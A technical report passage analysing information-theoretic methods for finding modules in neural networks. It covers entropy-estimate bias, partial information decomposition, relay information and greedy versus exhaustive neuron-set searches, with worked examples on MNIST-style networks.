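If the measured entropy is right, it is strong evidence that a few patterns dominate. A shortage of images can't explain such a low value, because a layer with a million equally likely patterns would have given an estimate of about 15.8 bits. But the value is surprisingly close to the entropy of the labels. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) gives 3.319 bits for the MNIST test labels, and the training labels have 3.320 bits.

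The binned layer could have this entropy only if each digit produced almost exactly one pattern. Roughly 6,000 differently written 3s, for example, would all have to produce the same 20 zeros and ones. If each neuron independently differed from its usual state for a digit on 1% of images, this would add about 1.6 bits. The total would then be about 4.9 bits, provided that different digits rarely shared a pattern. Even if each neuron differed on only one image in a thousand, this would add 0.23 bits.

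So either the binned neurons hardly ever vary within a digit, or the reported figure is the entropy of something else, such as the labels or the network's answers. A count of the patterns that occurred would help settle this, but Hintze and Adami don't report one. Their cluster analysis can't replace it because it uses activations from before binning. The images of one digit can form a single cluster and still produce many patterns, if the cluster crosses the bin boundaries of several neurons.

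Converting entropy to a number of states is also a problem, because the $M$ in the bias formula counts every state that can occur, however rare. When this number is unknown, the usual substitute is the number of states observed, as *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) and *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) describe. Suppose ten common patterns cover 95% of the images equally, and each of the other 3,000 images has its own pattern. The entropy is then 4.02 bits, which converts to 16 effective states, although 3,010 patterns occur. The bias formula gives 0.036 bits for 3,010 states, about 200 times as much as for 16.

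Results from other networks suggest that ten is too low. In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) recorded which ReLU neurons were on for each image. In networks with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, images shared a few patterns when the layer was very narrow, but almost every image had its own pattern once the layer was wide enough.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* includes networks closer in size to the digit network, with 21 neurons in three hidden layers of seven. They read MNIST images reduced to a few numbers each. With 10 to 20 numbers per image, the 10,000 test images produced between about 1,000 and 1,250 on/off patterns. The digit network might not produce as many, because it has fewer layers and a different activation function.

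Even 1,250 patterns wouldn't necessarily undermine the method. With 60,000 images, the entropy estimate would be only about 0.015 bits too low. The estimate of mutual information could be up to about 0.14 bits too high for the ten digits, or 0.015 bits too high for a yes/no question about one digit. With 10,000 patterns, these errors in mutual information could reach about 1.1 and 0.12 bits, which are large compared with the maximum scores of 3.32 and 0.47 bits. Hintze and Adami may therefore be right that sampling errors are small, even if there are many more than ten patterns.

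### Correcting the bias in larger layers

The number of possible patterns doubles with every added neuron, so in larger layers almost every image soon has its own pattern. *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) describes a large literature on correcting the resulting bias in entropy estimates. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* tests four corrections and groups its results by occupancy, the number of observed patterns divided by the number of images.

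The corrections were small and hardly needed at occupancies below 0.05, and none of them worked above 0.9. There, Miller–Madow subtracted 5.4 bits on average and produced negative information, which is impossible. The other three left the estimate within 0.07 bits of the label entropy, the maximum possible value, because their corrections to the pattern entropy and the joint entropy nearly cancel when almost every image has its own pattern.

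Repeating the experiment with different random starting weights doesn't reveal the bias. The estimates varied by 0.148 bits at low occupancy and by only 0.025 bits at occupancies above 0.3, where the bias was much larger. The paper therefore recommends reporting the occupancy with every estimate.

It also tries merging patterns for which the network performs nearly the same linear calculation. On MNIST images reduced to 10 or more numbers, this brought the estimate to 0.27 to 0.43 bits below the maximum for networks with 15 neurons per layer. The estimate for networks with 50 neurons per layer stayed at the maximum because there were almost no patterns to merge.

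### Shuffled labels

Researchers can also check for bias by shuffling the labels among the images, leaving the hidden patterns alone, and recalculating the information. The true value is now zero, so whatever remains is bias, which they can subtract from the original estimate. If every image has its own pattern, the shuffled and original estimates are both 3.32 bits. The check then reveals the bias, but the subtraction gives zero whatever the true value is.

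Subtracting the information estimated from shuffled data can also overcorrect for bias. In a well-trained network, most patterns occur with only one digit, but shuffling spreads each common pattern over all ten. The shuffled data then have more combinations of pattern and digit than the real data, which makes their bias larger.

A different control is to shuffle the labels before training. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* does this on a synthetic dataset with seven classes and measures the information about the true labels. With 25 neurons in each of three layers, shuffling lowered the estimate only from 2.535 to 2.433 bits, although accuracy on the true labels was 15.9%. Occupancy was about 0.25, well short of one pattern per point. The paper's explanation is that points of the same class lie close together, so dividing the input space finely separates the classes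 even if the network hasn't learned them. High information in a set of neurons therefore doesn't prove that training produced it.

### Estimators that don't need bins

Nearest-neighbour estimators work on continuous activations. The best known, the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger (KSG) estimator, measures how close together data points lie instead of counting how many share a bin. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives about 20 dimensions as a practical limit, and the digit network's hidden layer is at that limit.

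*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) tested KSG on 500-dimensional data with a known mutual information of 4 bits. The estimate didn't approach the correct value even when extrapolated to infinite data. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) excluded nearest-neighbour methods from most of its synthetic tests because computing distances in high dimensions was too computationally demanding.

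Gaussian estimators need less data because they assume a simple shape for the distribution. If they use only correlations, they miss purely synergistic information, as in the XOR examples. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* finds that estimators that assume linear-Gaussian data are unreliable for nonlinear data. It also rejects sliced mutual information, which averages mutual information over random one-dimensional projections, because the average is a different quantity from mutual information and can violate the data-processing inequality.

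Neural estimators train a second network to distinguish real pairs of values from randomly matched ones. Two common versions are InfoNCE and SMILE. In the same 2025 paper, SMILE's estimates were closest to the true values but varied more, while InfoNCE's were stable but too low when the true information was high. An InfoNCE estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is the number of examples compared at once. For a batch of 128 the limit is 7 bits, above the 3.32 bits of the digit label. In the 2026 benchmark, neural estimators of this kind were robust to the dimension of image representations, but plain InfoNCE was too slow on the MNIST tests.

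InfoNCE has another drawback for finding modules, because it estimates a lower bound. For an accurate network, a lower bound on the remainder's information about the digit gives an upper bound on the relay information. The error may differ between remainders, so the set with the higher estimate may not have the higher score. Each candidate set would also need its own trained estimator.

Decision forests, which combine many branching sequences of yes/no tests, may suit this problem better because the digit label is categorical and the activations are continuous. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* recommends them over KSG for such data in high dimensions, because they divide the data according to its structure instead of relying on distances to a fixed number of neighbours.

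## Separating redundant, unique and joint information

Even a perfectly estimated score is only one number per set of neurons, so it can't show how the set holds its information. Two neurons may hold the same bit about the class, different bits, or a bit that is readable only from both. The pair carries exactly 1 bit both when the neurons hold the same bit and when the bit is their XOR, but losing either neuron destroys the information only in the XOR case.

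Three-way information tells these two cases apart, but it is only redundancy minus synergy, so equal amounts of the two cancel.

### Four terms for two neurons

Partial information decomposition (PID) gives redundancy and synergy separate values. Williams and Beer introduced it in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010). For a target $T$, such as the class, and two neurons $S_1$ and $S_2$, it has four terms. Redundant information (Red) is available from either neuron, unique information ($U_1$ or $U_2$) from only one of them, and synergistic information (Syn) only from both together. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, set out the three equations that connect these terms to mutual information:

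$$\begin{aligned} I(T;S_1,S_2) &= \mathrm{Red}+U_1+U_2+\mathrm{Syn} \\ I(T;S_1) &= \mathrm{Red}+U_1 \\ I(T;S_2) &= \mathrm{Red}+U_2 \end{aligned}$$

Three equations can't determine four unknowns. For example, suppose two independent bits, $A$ and $B$, identify the class. In the first network, neuron 1 holds $A$ and neuron 2 holds $B$. In the second, both neurons hold $A$, and $B$ is the XOR of two further bits, one in each neuron. In both networks, each neuron alone carries 1 bit about the class and the pair carries 2. But all the information in the first network is unique, while the second has 1 bit of redundant information and 1 bit of synergistic information.

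PID therefore needs a definition of one of the terms, usually redundancy. To define it, Williams and Beer calculate how much information each of the two neurons provides, on average, about one particular value of the target. They take the smaller amount, repeat this for every value, and average the results.

If the target is a fair coin flip and both neurons copy it, each neuron provides 1 bit about either value of the target, so the redundancy is 1 bit and the other terms are zero. If the neurons are independent fair coin flips and the target is their XOR, neither neuron alone provides any information about the target, so the redundant and unique terms are zero and the synergy is 1 bit.

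In the AND case, the target is 1 only if both neurons are 1, as with the class $A=B=1$ in the four-class network. The target's entropy is 0.811 bits, of which each neuron alone provides 0.311. Because the neurons are interchangeable, the smaller of the amounts they provide always equals the larger, so the redundancy is 0.311 bits. This leaves no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy.

Two neurons can have redundant information about a target even if they are independent of each other. For example, when both are 0, either one is enough to rule out a target of 1.

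### What relay information includes

The sources in a PID can also be groups of neurons. Let the relay set $Y_R$ be one source and the remainder $Y_0$ the other. For a network that is always right, relay information is what the relay set adds once the remainder is known:

$$\begin{aligned} I_R &= I(X_{in};Y_R,Y_0)-I(X_{in};Y_0) \\ &= (\mathrm{Red}+U_R+U_0+\mathrm{Syn})-(\mathrm{Red}+U_0) \\ &= U_R+\mathrm{Syn} \end{aligned}$$

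Relay information thus excludes any information that the remainder also carries. The simple score, $I(X_{in};Y_R)$, is the sum of the redundant and unique parts, so it excludes the synergy.

In the AND case, each neuron's 0.5 bits of relay information are all synergy, so the two neurons' scores add up to more than the pair's score. Two exact copies each score zero because all their information is redundant, so a search that scores neurons one at a time can give wrong results.

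A relay score of zero can therefore mean that a set carries no information or that the remainder duplicates all of it. A researcher can tell these cases apart by also calculating the simple score, which is zero only if the set carries no information by itself. The difference between the two scores is redundancy minus synergy again, so the two scores still don't determine all four terms.

### Competing definitions and too many terms

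A well-known weakness of Williams and Beer's definition is that it depends only on how much each neuron reveals about each class, not on whether the neurons reveal the same thing. If neuron 1 holds $A$ and neuron 2 holds $B$, each provides 1 bit about every class. The smaller amount is always 1 bit, so the definition gives a redundancy of 1 bit although the neurons hold different bits.

Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Quantifying Unique Information* (2014). They define the unique information of neuron 1 as the lowest value of $I(T;S_1\mid S_2)$ over all joint distributions that preserve each neuron's own relation to the target. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses this definition.

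Ehrlich and colleagues use a measure based on shared exclusions. It defines redundancy as the information gained from learning that at least one of the two neurons is in its observed state. They chose it partly because small errors in the estimated probabilities change the result only slightly.

The table applies all three definitions to the same four cases. Each entry gives, in bits, the redundant information, the unique information of each neuron, and the synergy.

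| Target | Williams and Beer | Bertschinger and colleagues | Shared exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied by both neurons | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| XOR of the neurons | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | −0.585 / 0.585 / 0.415 |
| AND of the neurons | 0.311 / 0 / 0.5 | 0.311 / 0 / 0.5 | 0.123 / 0.189 / 0.311 |
| The pair of independent bits | 1 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 0.415 / 0.585 / 0.415 |

The redundancy for XOR is negative because learning that at least one neuron is in its observed state lowers the probability of the correct answer from a half to a third.

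No definition is generally accepted. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) notes that the literature contains many definitions, which meet different requirements. Relay information does not depend on which definition is used, because the unique and synergistic parts have the same sum under all of them. In the table, this sum is 0 for the copy, 0.5 for AND, and 1 for the other two cases.

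A bigger obstacle is that the number of terms grows quickly with the number of neurons. Three neurons require 18 terms, because PID also needs terms such as the information available either from neuron 3 alone or from neurons 1 and 2 together. Five neurons require 7,579 terms and six require over 7.8 million, so a full decomposition of the digit network's 20 hidden neurons is impossible in practice. Dividing the layer into a relay set and a remainder keeps the number at four, but it doesn't show how the neurons inside the relay set share their information.

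### Complexity from layer to layer

Ehrlich and colleagues condense all the terms into a single number, representational complexity. This is the average number of neurons that one has to observe together to read a piece of information about the class:

$$C=\frac{1}{I(T;S)}\sum_\alpha \Pi_\alpha\, m_\alpha$$

Here $\Pi_\alpha$ is the size of a term in bits, and $m_\alpha$ is the smallest number of neurons needed to provide it. If single neurons provide all the information, $C$ is 1. For AND, $C$ is 1.62 under Williams and Beer's definition and 1.38 under the shared-exclusions definition.

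They trained 20 seven-layer networks on MNIST. Three of the layers in each network had only five neurons, so that a full decomposition was possible. Each neuron could take only eight values during both training and analysis. The networks reached about 95% accuracy on test images. Complexity fell during training and was lower in later layers. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, showed the same pattern in its last two five-neuron layers, and complexity there ended close to 1.

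The University of Göttingen's *Looking deep into the Network* (2023), a press release about the study, quotes Ehrlich as saying the neurons become specialised. Low complexity is consistent with specialisation but doesn't prove it, because the measure treats both redundant and unique information as readable from a single neuron. For example, five identical neurons have a complexity of 1, and so do ten neurons that each detect a different digit.

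For wider layers, Ehrlich and colleagues considered decomposing a random sample of five neurons but found this unsound. A sample misses synergy among more than five neurons. It can also make information look synergistic when a neuron outside the sample provides it alone.

They prefer to merge the neurons into groups and treat each group as one source. If every group has $d$ neurons, the true complexity lies between the grouped value and $d$ times that value. If the digit network's 20 neurons are split into five groups of four, a grouped value of 1.2 would mean a true value between 1.2 and 4.8.

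### Synergistic groups in wider layers

Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, avoid the explosion of terms by using O-information. For a collection $Z$ of $n$ variables it is

$$\Omega(Z)=(n-2)H(Z)+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[H(Z_j)-H(Z\setminus Z_j)\right]$$

where $Z\setminus Z_j$ means all the variables except $Z_j$. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value means that synergy does. For three variables it equals the three-way information. A set of $n$ identical fair coins scores $n-2$ bits. If one of the variables instead shows whether the number of heads among $n-1$ independent coins is odd, the score is $-(n-2)$. The formula needs only $2n+1$ entropies, or 43 for a label and 20 neurons.

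Clauw and colleagues trained 20 MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons. In each layer, they looked for the groups of neurons that had the highest and lowest O-information together with the label. They checked every group of six neurons, then enlarged the best group by one neuron at a time. Redundancy was dominant in the first hidden layer, and synergy was dominant in the last.

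They also tested whether the synergistic neurons mattered for the task by resetting the weights of the most synergistic groups and retraining only those neurons. This lost less accuracy than choosing neurons at random or by their individual mutual information with the class. Choosing by individual mutual information did about as well as choosing at random.

These results seem to conflict with those of Ehrlich and colleagues, who found less reliance on joint information in later layers, but the two measures differ. O-information treats the label like any other variable, so it also counts redundancy unrelated to the class. For example, if three neurons all copy the same bit about stroke thickness, the O-information of the neurons and the label together is 1 bit, even if thickness is independent of the digit.

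Clauw and colleagues also estimated entropies by transforming each variable to a Gaussian, a method that can't detect a pure XOR. If they transformed the digit labels the same way, the labels would become points on a scale, with 8 closer to 9 than to 1.

The trend may depend on the measure even within one network. When Ehrlich and colleagues used an alternative measure of joint information on their own MNIST networks, the measured value didn't fall from layer to layer.

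### Training neurons to divide the information

*What Should a Neuron Aim For?* (Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2024) uses PID to train a network instead of analysing one. Each hidden neuron has three inputs: the image, the label and the outputs of other hidden neurons. Training adjusts each neuron's weights to increase a weighted sum of the 18 PID terms plus the randomness of the neuron's output. The researchers test the network without the label input.

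An intuitive goal for a neuron is to maximise the information that the image and the label share but the other neurons don't provide. With 100 hidden neurons, a network trained this way reached 92.8% accuracy on MNIST. Searching for better weights raised this to 94.9%. With 2,000 hidden neurons the accuracy was 97.5%, compared with 98.0% for backpropagation, the standard training method.

Only four of the weights were crucial. The optimised goal strongly rewarded information about the label that other neurons lacked, and strongly penalised irrelevant information that other neurons already had. It also slightly rewarded relevant information that neurons shared, and the best goal for CIFAR-10 emphasised this sharing more. Some redundancy between neurons may therefore help the network, although relay information does not count it.

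### Synergy in language models

Studies of language models have mostly measured attention heads, components that combine information from different positions in a text. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) recorded the activity of the heads in several models on prompts from six categories of cognitive task. It used an extension of PID for signals that change over time to calculate synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads. The most synergistic heads were in the middle layers.

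According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), this synergistic core is absent before training, and disabling its heads harms performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant heads does. This is evidence that the pattern matters to the model's behaviour. However, the synergy values cover only pairs of heads, because a full decomposition is intractable, so information that seems synergistic in a pair could still be available from a third head alone.

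*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) examined triples of heads in three models, including GPT-2 and BERT, and every triple it computed was redundant. The triples came from early layers, so this doesn't contradict the finding of a synergistic core. The result also depends on an approximation under which the score for any pair equals its mutual information.

### Relevance and replaceability

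A neuron's relay information may be low because the neuron has little to do with the class or because other neurons duplicate it. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) measure these two properties separately in convolutional networks. These networks apply each filter at every position in an image, and the outputs of one filter form a channel. The study covers three architectures (ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2), each trained five times on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

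A channel's task relevance is its estimated mutual information with the margin between the network's score for the correct class and its highest score for any other class. Its replaceability depends on whether its peers, the other channels in the same layer, can perform its function. Safaai and colleagues describe replaceability using input capture, which is how strongly the channel responds to variation in its input, and peer overlap, which is how much information it shares with an average peer. A channel with high input capture and low peer overlap should be hard to replace.

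After training, input capture and task relevance were almost unrelated within a layer, with an average rank correlation of 0.012. The correlation was about 0.7 before training in both ResNet-18 and VGG-16, and it fell within the first ten or so passes through the data.

PID redundancy about the task didn't measure replaceability either. Safaai and colleagues initially defined this redundancy as the smaller of two channels' individual information about the margin. This has the same weakness as Williams and Beer's definition, because it doesn't depend on whether the channels resemble each other. The redundancy scores correlated at 0.99 with task relevance and about 0.05 with peer overlap. With Bertschinger and colleagues' definition, redundancy still followed task relevance much more closely than peer overlap.

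To find out how many peers it takes to explain a channel, they used a greedy search:

1. Predict the channel's activation from all its candidate peers with linear regression, and record the share of its variance that they explain.
2. Build up a smaller set of peers, one at a time.
3. Stop when the set explains at least 95% as much variance as all the candidates do, or when it contains ten peers.

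The average set grew from about 1.5 channels near the input to 7 or 8 in the deepest layers. In the early layers, 28–48% of channels needed only one peer. In the deepest layers, 67–78% reached the limit of ten, so the average there would probably have been higher without the limit. Training also enlarged the sets, raising the average across six layers from 3.08 to 4.27 in ten runs of ResNet-18.

The size of the set was a poor guide to which channels a network can lose. Safaai and colleagues disabled 2,720 channels one at a time, without retraining, and measured how much the network's error increased. When they compared channels with similar input capture, removing the one with the larger set did less harm in only 47.4% of cases, slightly worse than chance.

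One reason is that set size doesn't show how well the peers explain the channel. Suppose all the peers together explain 10% of a channel's variance and one of them explains 9.6%. The search stops at that one peer, even though no combination of peers could replace the channel. Dividing the explained variance by set size was more useful. Adding this ratio to low input capture identified the less harmful channel 55.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% for input capture alone.

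They also pruned 10% to 95% of the networks' channels and then briefly retrained the networks. In all three architectures, the best score based on input capture or peer overlap preserved more accuracy than the best score based on task relevance, by 6.6 to 10.1 percentage points on average over the pruning range. In VGG-16, however, removing the channels with the smallest weights worked even better.

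The most direct test replaced a disabled channel with a prediction from eight of its peers. Among channels whose removal had noticeably increased the error, this helped in 84.3% of cases and typically undid about two thirds of the increase. Among channels of similar task relevance, the replacement undid more of the increase when the peers predicted the channel well, and the remaining differences in relevance had no effect. The peers often held the missing information, but the network needed newly fitted weights to use it.

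## Searching for the neurons that make up a module

Even with a perfect score, a researcher still has to choose which sets to compare. A layer of $N$ neurons has $2^N$ possible splits into a relay set and a remainder, so each extra neuron doubles the number to check. The digit network has about a million splits, but a layer of 30 neurons would have over a billion, so a practical search has to skip most of them.

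### Greedy removal

Hintze and Adami call their search the shrinking subset aggregation algorithm. It is greedy, meaning that it takes whichever step looks best at the moment and never goes back on it. For one digit, it works as follows:

1. Put all 20 neurons in the relay set and leave the remainder empty.
2. Move one neuron to the remainder on trial, score the 19 that are left, and put the neuron back. Do this for every neuron.
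3. Keep the set of 19 with the highest score. The neuron missing from it moves to the remainder for good.
4. Repeat with the smaller set until no neurons are left.

The search computes 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 scores, or $N(N+1)/2$ for a layer of $N$ neurons. It produces an order of removal and one candidate set of each size. It runs separately for each digit, so the same neuron can belong to the modules of several digits.

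### Three versions of the score

The 2023 paper's formula, algorithm listing and proof each imply a different score to calculate in step 2.

The formula defines what this report calls the relay version, which conditions on the remainder, including the neuron being tested, $a$. If the network is always right, the score is $H(X_{in}\mid Y_0,a)$. In that case, the search removes the neuron that, together with those already removed, provides the least information about the class.

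In the listing version, which Hintze and Adami also print in the journal edition, the score is conditional on the old remainder, without $a$. The neuron on trial is then in neither part of the layer, and the score becomes

$$I(X_{in};X_{out};Y_R\setminus a\mid Y_0)=I(X_{in};X_{out}\mid Y_0)-I(X_{in};X_{out}\mid Y\setminus a)$$

where $Y\setminus a$ means every neuron in the layer except $a$. The first term on the right is the same for every candidate. The last term doesn't depend on which neurons the search has already removed, so the candidates keep the same ranking in every round. Taken literally, the listing would only rank neurons by what the whole layer loses without each of them, and 20 scores would be enough.

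The proof uses a plain version, $I(X_{out};Y_R\setminus a)$, which is the mutual information between the output and the neurons that are left. It omits the remainder.

The listing also selects the minimum score, whereas the text keeps the most informative set. Selecting the minimum would first remove the neuron whose loss does the most damage, so this is probably a mistake in the listing. *Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Sardar, Khan and colleagues, 2023), a later study co-authored by Hintze, agrees with the text and describes the search as removing the neuron with the least impact on relay information.

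It is less clear which conditioning Hintze and Adami used in their experiments. The public code repository, Hintzelab's *Entropy Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, mentions a greedy algorithm in its description but doesn't specify the score. The figures in the paper show particular relay information, which suggests the relay version, but two remarks in the text fit the plain version better.

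If two groups of neurons hold the same information, removing any one neuron from either group doesn't change the plain score. The relay score usually falls, because the removed neuron is now part of the remainder and reveals something about the class from there. A set can also lose all its information when any one of its neurons is removed. If the class is the XOR of two neurons, removing either one lowers the plain score from 1 bit to 0, but the relay score stays at 1 bit.

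### The versions applied to four neurons

The choice matters even in a tiny network. In the earlier four-class network, neuron 1 equals $A$, neuron 2 equals $B$ and neuron 3 is constant. Here we add a neuron 4 that copies neuron 1. The table shows which neuron each version removes and the score of the remaining set. Ties are common, and the lowest-numbered neuron is removed first.

| Removal | Relay version | Listing version | Plain version |
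|---|---|---|---|
| First | neuron 3 (2 bits left) | neuron 1 (2 bits left) | neuron 1 (2 bits left) |
| Second | neuron 1 (1 bit left) | neuron 3 (1 bit left) | neuron 3 (2 bits left) |
| Third | neuron 4 (1 bit left) | neuron 4 (1 bit left) | neuron 2 (1 bit left) |
| Fourth | neuron 2 (0 bits left) | neuron 2 (0 bits left) | neuron 4 (0 bits left) |

The relay version has to remove the constant neuron first, because moving either copy of $A$ to the remainder would reveal $A$. The plain version can remove a copy first, since the other copy still provides the same bit.

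The two versions also give modules of different sizes. The relay version finds a set whose information is not available anywhere else in the layer, so its smallest set with the full 2 bits is {1, 2, 4}, which contains both copies. The plain version finds a small set from which one could read the answer, and {2, 4} is enough for that. But neuron 4 might be an inert copy with no connection to the output, in which case {2, 4} isn't the pair that the network uses.

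### What the proof establishes

A greedy search can go wrong if removing either of two neurons alone loses a lot of information but removing both loses little. Hintze and Adami call this a deceptive removal and prove that it can't happen under the plain score.

Suppose the relay set contains three neurons. Removing neuron 1 costs

$$\Delta I_1=I(X_{out};Y_1\mid Y_2,Y_3)$$

and the costs of removing neurons 2 and 3 have the same form. Removing neurons 1 and 2 together costs

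$$\Delta I_{12}=I(X_{out};Y_1,Y_2\mid Y_3)=I(X_{out};Y_2\mid Y_3)+\Delta I_1$$

Conditional mutual information is never negative, so $\Delta I_{12}\ge\Delta I_1$. Swapping the labels gives $\Delta I_{12}\ge\Delta I_2$. Removing the pair therefore loses at least as much information as removing either neuron alone, and so at least as much as removing the single neuron in the set whose removal loses the least. The same argument works for larger groups.

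The inequality also holds for networks with redundancy, although Hintze and Adami limit the result to networks without it. If two neurons are exact copies, removing one loses no information and removing both may lose a lot, which is consistent with the inequality. But redundancy can make false the stronger claim that greedy removal finds the most informative set of every size.

That claim requires the best sets to be nested, so that the best set of two neurons lies inside the best set of three, and so on. The proof doesn't show this. For example, let neurons $A$ and $B$ be independent fair coin flips, and let the question be whether both are 1. A third neuron, $C$, gives the answer directly but is wrong about 7% of the time, so it carries about 0.5 bits. The plain scores are:

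| Set | Information about the answer (bits) |
|---|---|
| $A$, $B$ and $C$ | 0.81 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0.81 |
| $C$ and either $A$ or $B$ | 0.63 |
| $C$ alone | 0.50 |
| $A$ or $B$ alone | 0.31 |

Greedy removal discards $C$ first, because $A$ and $B$ together determine the answer. It then has to drop $A$ or $B$, and the remaining neuron has 0.31 bits. The best single neuron is $C$, with 0.50 bits, but the search can't restore a neuron after removing it.

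This example falls under Hintze and Adami's exception for redundancy, since $C$ repeats part of what $A$ and $B$ provide. But excluding redundancy isn't enough. Suppose the class consists of a fair coin flip with 1 bit of entropy and two uneven coin flips with 0.81 bits each, all independent. Two neurons hold the fair flip as their XOR, and two others each hold one of the uneven flips. No neuron repeats another's information.

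The search first removes a neuron with an uneven flip, because this loses 0.81 bits, whereas removing either XOR neuron would lose 1 bit. It then removes the other uneven flip for the same reason. This leaves the XOR pair, which holds 1 bit in total, although the two discarded neurons together hold 1.62 bits. If the search had instead removed one XOR neuron, losing 1 bit, it could have removed the other with no further loss.

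The relay version gets both of these examples right but fails on exact copies. Suppose two neurons hold the same fair flip, worth 1 bit, and a third holds an independent uneven flip, worth 0.81 bits. Moving the third neuron to the remainder leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the class, while moving either copy leaves only 0.81 bits, so the search removes the third neuron first. It then removes one of the copies, after which the remainder determines the class and the score is zero. The best single neuron was the third, which scores 0.81 bits when both copies are in the remainder.

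### Greedy and exhaustive search compared

Hintze and Adami checked the greedy search against an exhaustive search, which was feasible because the networks had only twenty hidden neurons. They did this for each digit, both in an ordinary network and in a composite one assembled from ten separately trained digit detectors with two hidden neurons each. The exhaustive search scored all 1,048,575 non-empty relay sets, about 5,000 times as many as the greedy search.

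They report that fewer than 0.9% of sets had more information than the one the greedy search found. This is far better than choosing at random, but it doesn't mean the search found the best set 99% of the time. There are 184,756 sets of ten neurons, so if the percentage applies within each size, as many as 1,662 of them could have more information than the greedy choice. The paper also doesn't give the difference in bits, which could be negligible even where many sets score higher.

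Hintze and Adami attribute the failures to sampling noise and redundant sets. The XOR example suggests that synergy could be a third cause if they used the plain version. They expect more failures in highly redundant networks and note that the failure rate will also depend on the task and the amount of data.

On a 3.5 GHz desktop computer with all 60,000 training images, the greedy search took about 30 seconds for all ten digits, while the exhaustive search took about 24 hours. At the same speed per set, checking every set in a layer of 30 neurons would take nearly three years.

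Hintze and Adami conjecture from these figures that the greedy search could handle 1,000 neurons in 24 hours. The number of scores supports this estimate. A layer of 1,000 neurons needs 500,500 scores per digit, about 2,400 times as many as a layer of 20. Multiplying 30 seconds by 2,400 gives roughly 20 hours.

But the estimate assumes that each score takes equally long to calculate. A program that rereads every neuron's state for each score would have 50 times as many states to read, so it would take about 41 days instead of 20 hours. For the relay version, a better program could avoid the rereading by giving each remainder pattern a number and updating it as neurons are added.

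The shortage of images is harder to avoid. With 1,000 neurons, nearly every image is likely to have its own activation pattern, so large sets of neurons appear to determine the digit perfectly. This makes the early removals arbitrary in the plain version and the later removals arbitrary in the relay version, where the remainder is large by then and every score is close to zero. Those later removals include the neurons that are supposed to form the module. The conjecture about running time may therefore be right, but the result may not be meaningful.

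### Following ties and growing sets

Ties are the most obvious weakness of greedy removal. Hintze and Adami describe a layer of ten neurons in which three form a relay and two others hold the same information. Once the search has discarded the five irrelevant neurons, removing any one of the rest loses no information. If the search next removes one of the three, the pair becomes the module. But if it removes one of the pair, the module has three neurons, which isn't the smallest possible set.

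They suggest following every branch when scores tie, but they didn't try it because they don't expect redundant sets to be prominent in many networks. The number of branches could grow quickly. If a layer consists of ten neurons and an exact copy of each, a complete module needs one neuron from every pair, and there are 1,024 ways to choose them. Inexact copies rarely tie exactly, so branching would need a rule for how close two scores must be, and sampling noise would affect which branches the search follows.

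A search can also grow a set instead of shrinking it. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (2025) does this for recordings from animals, including 1,485 neurons in a mouse's hippocampus. To explain one neuron's activity, it starts with no inputs and at each step adds the neuron that helps most. It stops when the resulting model reproduces how often the neuron is active at the same time as each other neuron, to within two standard deviations.

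Growing a set is attractive when the set is small compared with the layer, because the early steps involve few neurons and therefore need less data. But it can miss synergy, since neither member of an XOR pair helps on its own and adding the first one brings no gain. Greedy removal under the plain score starts with both members, so it detects the loss from removing either.

*Identification of functional information subgraphs in complex networks* (Bettencourt and Gintautas, 2007) describes a way to look for joint contributions directly. It breaks down the information that a set of nodes provides about another node into a sum of terms, each obtained by conditioning on one more node than the last. Higher-order terms can reveal relations that don't appear between pairs of nodes, but the number of groups to examine grows with every node added.

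### Choosing neurons without labels

All the searches above require specifying what the neurons should predict. In *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (September 2026), Mele, Castagna and colleagues choose neurons using only the activation patterns. Their score, mapping entropy, comes from the study of large biological molecules. *Low-resolution descriptions of model neural activity reveal hidden features* (2024) had already applied it to a Hopfield model, a network that stores patterns as stable states.

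Mele and colleagues reduce each activation to its sign, so an image produces a pattern of pluses and minuses across the hidden layer. If only some neurons are kept, several full patterns may look the same. The method adds up the probabilities of these patterns, divides the total evenly among them, and compares the result, $\bar p$, with the true probabilities, $p$:

$$S_{map}=\sum_{\phi}p(\phi)\log\frac{p(\phi)}{\bar p(\phi)}$$

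Here $\phi$ stands for a full pattern. The best set of a given size has the lowest mapping entropy. If one pattern occurs for half of the images and two others for a quarter each, merging the two rarer patterns adds nothing to the mapping entropy, while merging the common one with a rare one adds 0.06 bits.

The score therefore penalises merging patterns of unequal frequency, which isn't the same as losing information about the class. In the four-class network, all four patterns are equally common, so keeping only the constant neuron gives a mapping entropy of zero, the same as keeping the two neurons that identify the class.

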